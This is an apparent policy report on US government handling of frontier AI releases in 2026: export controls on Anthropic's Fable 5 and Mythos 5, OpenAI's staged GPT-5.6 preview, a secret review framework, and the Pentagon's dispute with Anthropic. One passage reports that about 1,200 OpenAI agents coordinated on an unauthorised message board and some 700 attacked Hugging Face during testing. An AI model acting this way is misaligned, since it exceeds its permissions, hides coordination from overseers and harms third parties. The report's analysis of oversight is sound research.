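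On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), these were more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies, that Commerce listed in an annex. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. Commerce could control the risk from Mythos 5 by naming its users, which was not possible for a public product like Fable 5. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

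### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, according to Anthropic, but also flags more harmless requests during coding and debugging. The company wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with the official's account that CAISI rejected Anthropic's first changes, unless the safeguards were strong overall but weak against this technique. CAISI has not published its tests of these safeguards, so the only public accounts of its conclusions are Anthropic's and the unnamed official's.

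The company also made four commitments to the government:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give agencies expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and its own staff will work alongside the testers.
- It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let the government test new safeguards, and share its reports on threats before publishing them. It will also join the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order set up.
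- It will create teams to work on shared research priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic described these commitments as a mix of current work and new proposals. It had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, so the first commitment extends an existing arrangement. The commitment to set aside computing power and staff for government work appears to go further.

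Lutnick attached a condition to the settlement, writing that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company failed to keep its commitments, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). The government can therefore threaten to restore the requirement if Anthropic breaks commitments the company calls voluntary, although the legal basis for that threat is doubtful.

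Kessler extended that threat to other companies. Lawyers had found no penalty in the June order for staying out of its framework. But when asked in July how the government could make the next lab come forward, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they did not follow the order's procedure.

### Whether safety improved

The new classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the reported technique, but the practical gain is small. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same flaws. An attacker might therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8 or another company's model. The classifier would be more valuable if it also stopped related techniques that could reach Fable 5's stronger abilities, but Anthropic did not report results for those.

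The extra false alarms could affect many more people than the technique itself. If users made a million ordinary debugging requests for every 100 attempts to use the technique, a classifier that stopped 99 of those attempts but wrongly flagged one ordinary request in 200 would interrupt 5,000 harmless requests. Anthropic did not give the real rate. Each interruption is minor because Opus 4.8 still answers, but some of the people affected are programmers trying to make their own software safer.

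The new arrangements for handling jailbreaks may help more in the long run. Anthropic began monitoring jailbreak reports around the clock and opened a programme for outside researchers to submit them. It also started drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it.

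A shared scale would have made the June 12 dispute between officials and Anthropic more precise. But the companies that drafted it would benefit from a high threshold for government action. By Anthropic's description, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two measures, so officials who relied on the scale might not have intervened. Research on lobbying suggests that companies would have the most influence over technical standards, because officials depend on companies for expertise.

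The shutdown also harmed security. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, called export controls "very poorly suited" to the government's aim because they kept the models from allies who needed them for cyber defence. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the controls ended. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could make labs less open with the government about their models. Anthropic's older models stayed available, which limited the harm to defenders.

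On the public evidence, the recall improved safeguards slightly but had considerable downsides. It would look more worthwhile if the government's tests found a more serious weakness than Amazon's report described, or if Anthropic's commitments lead to a better review of the next model.

### What the contacts achieved

Kessler told Congress that the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which he said was CAISI's job. A call could still have prompted the evaluation. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday, and the 90-minute demand came at 1 p.m. on Friday, so any new testing before that demand took less than a day. Officials had reportedly raised no objection to the launch. Without the warnings from Amazon and the other companies, they would probably have left Fable 5 on the market that week, though the NSA might have won its argument for controls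 later.

None of this shows that Amazon wanted a recall. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and that stake accounted for more than half of its record profits in the previous quarter, according to Fortune (2026). A government order that frightened Anthropic's investors would have hurt Amazon too. Amazon also develops competing models, so it might have gained something from Anthropic's trouble, but probably much less than it stood to lose. The motives of the five unnamed companies could matter more, particularly if some were direct competitors with no stake in Anthropic.

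Anthropic had many contacts with officials before the reversal, but its arguments seem to have achieved little by themselves. Officials heard on June 12 that other models could do the same thing and imposed the controls anyway. They relented after the company changed its safeguards, changed them again when CAISI and the NSA were dissatisfied, and promised further cooperation. According to Wingrove and Metz, US officials had told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with their concerns. The meetings mattered mainly because they let Anthropic find out what would satisfy the government and show that it had done it.

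Anthropic's access to officials probably sped up the reversal. The company could send engineers to Washington within two days and get its co-founder a meeting with the Commerce secretary, which a smaller developer might not have managed. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had also worked to repair relations with the company. But other pressures were growing, including complaints from allies and questions from members of Congress, so the speed of the reversal was not due to Anthropic's contacts alone.

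Anthropic also had a strong reason to settle. It had filed confidentially to go public, and Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that investors would worry about a company whose products the government could turn off. When asked in September whether he trusted Amodei, Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked," and added, "They're back on the right side," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

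## The staged release of GPT-5.6 and government testing before release

While Anthropic was still negotiating the return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, federal officials asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed without being ordered to. The administration was also building a permanent voluntary review process, and it kept the rules secret.

### What the testing agreements cover

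OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024 with the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI announced its agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI on May 5, 2026. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement included Meta.

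By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its testers look for abilities that matter to national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers often give them models with safeguards reduced or removed, so the testers can see what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing takes place on classified systems.

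The agreements give the government access to a model but apparently no control over its release. NIST calls the changes companies make afterwards "voluntary product improvements", and its announcement mentions no power to delay a launch or require changes. CAISI therefore depends on companies being willing to fix the problems its testers find.

In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could have taken over the session and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI's attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it repaired the flaws within one business day. The product was already available to customers, so the testing made it safer only after release.

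OpenAI had strong reason to fix those flaws, since they endangered its own customers and the fix was quick. A company has much less reason to act on a test result if that means delaying a launch.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been working with officials on the release of GPT-5.6 since before the Commerce directive of June 12, a source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*). By June 24, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked the company to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

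The source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on June 24. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

OpenAI's results partly support the comparison with Mythos. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a test of hacking skills while using about a third as much output. But Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk in OpenAI's internal safety policy. It found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

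OpenAI added that such thresholds could not capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as one reason for "a phased release". It might therefore have released GPT-5.6 gradually even without a government request, but it wrote that it was starting with a small group of partners because the government had asked.

Altman was blunter with his staff, telling them in a June 25 memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", The Information reported. He hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company described a looser process, in which it shared names and the government gave feedback.

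The preview began on June 26. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cites Bloomberg's count of 20 partners. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not disclose who they were or what kinds of organisations they were. CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI opened the model to the public on July 9 (Quartz, 2026), almost exactly when Altman had hoped.

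The request affected who got the model first and probably delayed the public release by up to two weeks. There is no public sign that it changed the safeguards. OpenAI had already built classifiers that check the model's answers as it writes them, and a larger model that reviews suspicious conversations. It had also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, or about 80 years on a single chip, for automated attacks against its own safeguards. CAISI has not published its results, so its tests may have led to fixes that outsiders don't know about.

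It is also unclear whether the delay made anyone safer. Thirteen days is little time to find and repair flaws in a browser or an operating system, and the benefit depends on whether the 20 partners included organisations that do that work. OpenAI objected that the process kept the best tools from "cyber defenders", among others.

OpenAI's previews may have prompted the request by showing officials what the model could do before launch. The company's close contact with the government also gave it a chance to settle the terms of a restriction.

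### Whether the government approved the release

A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a public launch. The White House denied this. In Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, an official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official cited the June order's clause against licensing.

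Better evidence came later, when the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four agencies for records about the review process and the government had to list what it was withholding. The list includes 28 messages to AI labs, dated June 25 to September 17, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a model, according to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a summary of the court document by the small news site Bot Mutiny. The government said it drew up the partner lists from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

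That fits Altman's memo well. Labs sent names, and officials wrote back with the ones they had cleared. The earliest message is dated the day before OpenAI's preview began, but it may not be about GPT-5.6, because the government was also clearing users for Mythos 5 that week. One of the 28 messages is a Commerce letter, possibly the one in which Lutnick listed more than 100 approved institutions for Anthropic.

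During a preview, the list of partners is the scope of the release, so officials who decided which partners to clear were helping to make a decision that the White House said belonged entirely to the companies. The White House denial could still be literally true if officials cleared individual partners but never formally approved the public launch.

### Gold Eagle and the choice of early users

On July 14 the administration launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had called for. The White House (2026) described it as a system in which open-source software partners and infrastructure companies receive reports of flaws and repair them. That description includes no role for it in deciding who may use a model.

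Three days later CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models (carried by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those of Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. One source expected that under the new mechanism the White House would decide who may test or use the most advanced models, according to a Romanian summary, Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*. A White House official replied that the government did not approve releases and that taking part was voluntary.

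*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) also linked the change to Gold Eagle. The withheld records support CNBC's main claim, but not that link. Officials were clearing partners 19 days before Gold Eagle began, and companies sent their customer lists to the National Cyber Director's office. Protect Democracy asked for Gold Eagle's terms of participation, but Bot Mutiny found no such record in the government's list. Gold Eagle may have taken on clearing partners later, but no public document shows this.

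Congress has more control over Gold Eagle than over the clearing of partners. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) explains that the clearinghouse appears to rely on a 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. That protection lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has since extended it twice for short periods. A senior official said at the launch that without it "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Lawmakers can therefore ask questions about Gold Eagle each time they renew the law, but they have no such regular opportunity to ask about emails between the White House and a lab.

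### The August framework

The June order gave officials until August 1 to create a lasting framework, and the companies took part in the work. OpenAI wrote in June that it was helping the administration develop "a repeatable process for future model releases". *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) cites an early July *Financial Times* report that officials were negotiating voluntary release standards with AI companies.

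Officials met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 they presented it to companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with some smaller ones, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that Google also attended.

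Sources told Axios that officials had earlier shared a draft and that industry "sent back red lines" (marked-up changes). Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the final text at the August meeting, so the companies were relying on memory. But before the meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited people familiar with the plans as saying that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see any details. Both accounts could be right if the companies had seen an early draft but not the final version, or if officials showed the draft to only some of them.

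The marked-up draft framework is the most direct evidence that companies tried to edit the government's rules for releasing models, but it is weak evidence of what they achieved. Unlike the draft of the June order, it has not become public, so outsiders cannot tell which changes the companies wanted or which ones officials accepted.

People who saw or heard about the final text have described some of its contents:

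- It covers closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It has no clear definition of "state of the art", according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).
- Companies submit models voluntarily, and the government reviews them under agreed security terms.
- The text specifies that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).
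- It has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that a model causes before its release.
- It does not require anyone to publish test results or reveal which companies took part, as CBS News reported in September.

The exemption for open models is close to what Meta requested in 2025. But many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and their developers have no reason to join a voluntary American scheme, which is another likely reason for the exemption. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them.

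That explanation does not justify leaving out American open models. Nobody can recall published weights, so a review before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. Some officials may have seen this, because The Daily Signal reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

The lack of incident reporting drew attention after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Protect Democracy cites an investigation by the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board and some 700 of them took part in the attack. The attack happened during testing, before any release, so a review that begins when a company is ready to launch a model could easily miss that kind of danger. California's SB 53 requires more on incident reporting than the federal framework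 does.

### The dispute over secrecy

An unnamed White House official said in August that the administration would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified. Protect Democracy requested the text of the AI testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on October 30 the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found, despite an agreement with the group in September.

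| Withheld records | Pages | Dates (2026) | Government's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | National security; the 2015 cyber law; confidential internal advice |
| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | May 24 | Confidential internal advice |
| 28 messages to labs about cleared partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security; the 2015 cyber law; confidential business information |

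The national security exemption applies only to classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons, and the framework was still secret.

The government identified only the draft order, from three days after Trump cancelled the first signing, as covering the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle. If officials wrote a fuller legal analysis of the framework itself, it is not on the list.

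More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, they argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs because officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. Companies that have seen the framework can design their tests and plan their launch dates around it, while the rest must decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. Nolan (2026) reported objections from smaller labs in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

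This advantage is probably modest among developers, because few small companies train closed models near the frontier, and the rest have nothing to submit. But "state of the art" is defined so vaguely that a growing company cannot tell when its models qualify. The advantage may be greater among companies that use the models. A security firm on the list of cleared partners can work with a new model weeks before its competitors, who do not know how the firm got on the list or how to join it.

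Semafor's *View* defends the secrecy. It acknowledges that secret tests do not inspire confidence, but argues that no one yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. It sees the reviews mainly as a way to give the government a head start on new abilities it could use for cyberattack and defence, which the government would want to keep private anyway.

If that is the purpose, the public should not treat a completed review as evidence that a model is safe. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues instead that the point of testing is to let people outside a company trust its claims, and that hiding the process invites suspicion of cronyism. It proposes publishing the criteria and the definition of a covered model, and keeping secret only the details that would help an attacker.

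This seems the better policy. Details of a hacking test could help an attacker, but it is hard to see how the definition of a covered model would. The June order had already disclosed that officials were worried about hacking, which weakens any objection that the definition would reveal which abilities concern them.

### When a voluntary arrangement stops being voluntary

No law required OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and releasing it to everyone on June 26 would not have breached the June order. OpenAI publicly criticised the process on the day the preview began, and officials did not visibly punish it. CBS News reported that by September, after OpenAI had submitted a later model, Astra, Altman was calling the review process "productive". The company may have cooperated simply because it thought this was good for business.

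But the request came within two weeks of the directive that took Anthropic's models offline. Lawyers had already doubted that the June order's framework would stay optional, and Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) listed national security scrutiny and reputational damage among the risks of not participating. A source told Axios that the August framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Roytburg and Nolan reported that Dean Ball called the system an "informal" licensing regime and that Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor" one.

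A threat can work even if officials never mention it and probably would not carry it out. Suppose a staged release costs a company 13 days of sales, and an export-control directive would cost it the equivalent of 65 days, including customers who leave for good. The company expects to lose less by agreeing if it thinks refusing carries more than a one-in-five chance of a directive.

One reasonable test is whether a company that refuses ends up worse off than if the government had never asked. The 2024 testing agreements seem to pass, since a developer that declined would mainly have lost the government's help in finding flaws. The GPT-5.6 request is harder to judge. If OpenAI had refused, it might have faced a licence requirement that officials would not otherwise have imposed. But officials who thought the model was as dangerous as Mythos might have restricted it anyway, in which case the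 request gave OpenAI a milder option than Anthropic got. The answer depends on what Commerce would have done without OpenAI's agreement, which is not in the public record.

Calling the arrangement voluntary also affects a company's rights. A licence applicant can normally expect published criteria and a decision it can challenge, but a company that agrees to a request has no decision to take to court. The government also does not have to show that Congress authorised it to restrict the release. The Cato Institute fears that officials might punish companies, which a company would struggle to prove without access to the criteria.

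Supporters of the arrangement can answer that a formal licensing system would probably be slower and harder to remove. OpenAI's preview lasted 13 days, whereas a statutory review with applications and appeals might have taken months. The informal arrangement therefore has advantages for a company that officials trust, but it offers little protection to one they distrust.

The administration could make it easier to believe that the scheme is voluntary by promising not to use export controls against a company just for declining a review. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made it harder to believe with the warning he gave other companies in July.

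## How treatment differed from company to company

Anthropic faced most of the federal pressure on AI companies in 2026. The White House limited who could use its Mythos model, the Pentagon barred it from defence work, and the Commerce Department took two of its models offline. OpenAI accepted a milder restriction, and the other large developers had no public clash on that scale over a release. The companies also differed in their politics, the strength of their models and when they released them, so there are several possible explanations for the unequal treatment.

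In the table, "unclear" means that public information does not settle whether officials reviewed, delayed or limited a release.

| Company | Relations with the administration | Federal contracts | Stated policy | 2026 releases and government action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trump attacked it in February; contacts with Wiles and Bessent improved from April | Up to $200 million from the Pentagon in 2025; excluded from Pentagon work since March 2026 | Federal power to block unsafe releases; backed SB 53 | Mythos Preview (April): White House stopped it adding users. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June): export-control directive. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (autumn): unclear |
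| OpenAI | The Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc.; Altman deals directly with Lutnick | Pentagon contract in 2025; further deal announced in February 2026 | Preemption; since the autumn, mandatory safeguards for the strongest models | GPT-5.5 (spring): less scrutiny than Mythos. GPT-5.6 (June): 13-day limited release at officials' request. GPT-6 models (autumn): Astra submitted for review, any limits unclear |
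| Google | Gave to the inauguration; settled Trump's lawsuit against YouTube | Pentagon contract in 2025 | Preemption and voluntary tests | Gemini 4 (autumn): unclear |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk talks to Trump directly | Pentagon contract in 2025 | Accepts voluntary CAISI tests | Grok 4.8: still unreleased on November 10 |
| Meta | Gave to the inauguration and the White House ballroom | Not among the four AI developers that won Pentagon contracts in 2025 | No export controls on open models | Unclear |
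| Microsoft | White House invited its chief executive to the cancelled May signing | Long-standing supplier of software and cloud services | Accepts voluntary CAISI tests; reportedly backed the 2025 moratorium | Unclear |

### Anthropic's two limits on military use

US defence and intelligence agencies had used and praised Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the relationship broke down. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, had looser terms than the commercial product and could be used to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber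 operations. Its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software could pick a target and fire without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on how Claude could be used and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not anticipate. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services, which left Michael little room to grant an exception.

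The two sides disagreed about who should decide how the military uses a product it has bought. Hegseth argued that limits like Anthropic's would give a supplier a veto over operations. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, but thought the company knew where its product fails and could decline to supply it for those uses. Early in the talks, Anthropic offered to consider exceptions if the department called in real time. Michael later treated this offer as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have ended the disagreement without a penalty.

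A remark about a military operation made things worse. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in the operation. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, identifies the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, based on press reports that Anthropic gave the court. Amodei told the Pentagon before it took action that Anthropic did not object to that use, and the government did not dispute this.

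### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He also warned he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

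Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determinations on March 3 under two laws.

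Agencies with no role in the dispute complied quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that Friday, and Bessent announced on Monday that the Treasury was ending all use of it. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with the company. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

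Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a staff memo published by *The Information*. He also wrote that officials disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept its limits.

Amodei was describing a competitor, and Lin's order mentions the OpenAI deal only through that published memo. The contract's terms matter for comparing how the two companies were treated. If OpenAI accepted the clause that Anthropic refused, the Pentagon had a reason to treat them differently. If officials allowed OpenAI similar limits under different wording, their objection was probably to Anthropic itself. The first possibility is more likely because Hegseth's January memo required the clause in every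 contract.

### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on March 9, because the law behind one of the designations sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin blocked the other designation and the wider bans on March 26. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation before it while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war.

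The final rulings also went in opposite directions.

| Question | Lin, California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | A procurement law on national security systems, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
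| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it could not respond beforehand | Yes, it received prompt notice and could respond afterwards |
| Outcome | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation upheld |

The 2018 Act defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage" a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that the definition covers only hostile acts. Judge Gregory Katsas rejected this argument for a 2-1 majority of the D.C. Circuit in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Katsas treated that as manipulating how the product works. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but found them irrelevant under the statute. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority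 Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the Act did require malice.

Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so Katsas's reading of the definition could cover OpenAI, Google or any other supplier. The majority also relied on facts particular to Anthropic, including its contract limits and the confusion over the military operation, but the ruling still gives officials wide discretion over which company to exclude. A company that wants to keep its Pentagon business therefore has reason to stay on good terms with the department and keep its safeguards acceptable to officials there.

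The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the D.C. Circuit distinguished the two cases by their statutes. The different statutes account for the courts' disagreement about intent, but not about why the Pentagon acted. Lin was also judging Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempted boycott, which were broader and showed more open anger, so she had more evidence of retaliation. But Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, after the same dispute.

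Michael's memo of March 2, the only analysis behind the designation that Lin reviewed, supports parts of both rulings. He wrote that the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, which fits the D.C. Circuit's account. He added that it increased further when the company became "increasingly hostile" through the press, which supports Lin's ruling because officials cannot lawfully punish a company for criticising them. The refusal alone might have led the government to end Anthropic's contract, but the attempt to stop private companies from doing business with Anthropic is hard to explain without the public criticism.

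The boycott that Hegseth announced was much wider than the designation his lawyers defended. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told Lin's court that the designation before her would not stop defence contractors from using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, or from using it under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon system. Contractors still face some risk from the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld, because it covers the use of Anthropic's products in Pentagon work.

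On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. They argued that no company can promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

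On November 18, the administration opposed a rehearing of Anthropic's case, saying it raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The rehearing request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because that court had overturned pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

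### What the court records add

Press accounts of the other disputes in 2026 rely mostly on unnamed people whose claims nobody had to prove. In the Anthropic case, each side could see and answer the other's evidence in court. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Two Anthropic executives replied in sworn declarations that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems. The government offered no contrary evidence and then dropped the claim. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the D.C. Circuit still found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply altered updates.

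Anthropic also submitted private correspondence to the court. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a threat, Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email fits Lin's view that officials did not really fear sabotage.

Apart from a contractor's report dated February 26, the documents in the government's file supporting the designation were from March 2 or 3 or from the lawsuit itself. Officials therefore wrote down most of their reasons after Trump and Hegseth had announced the result. The government also conceded in court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

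The parties chose most of the evidence the judges saw, and the only detailed account of the February 24 meeting comes from Heck, although the government did not dispute it. The judges also interpreted similar facts differently. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the stricter commercial version. Lin saw a minor problem that Anthropic had worked to fix, while the D.C. Circuit counted such refusals as support for the designation.

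None of this evidence concerns a release to the public, and no court ruled on the June export-control directive.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the case. TechNet and three other technology trade associations also filed in support, telling Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Many of the same companies lobby against Anthropic's positions on AI regulation.

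### Mythos and GPT-5.5 before June

The closest comparison between two companies' models comes from spring 2026. The White House reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos Preview to more organisations. Kahn reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as good, according to tests by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 to partners through a "trusted access" programme with looser limits than Anthropic's, and officials examined the expansion of that programme less closely than the expansion of access to Mythos.

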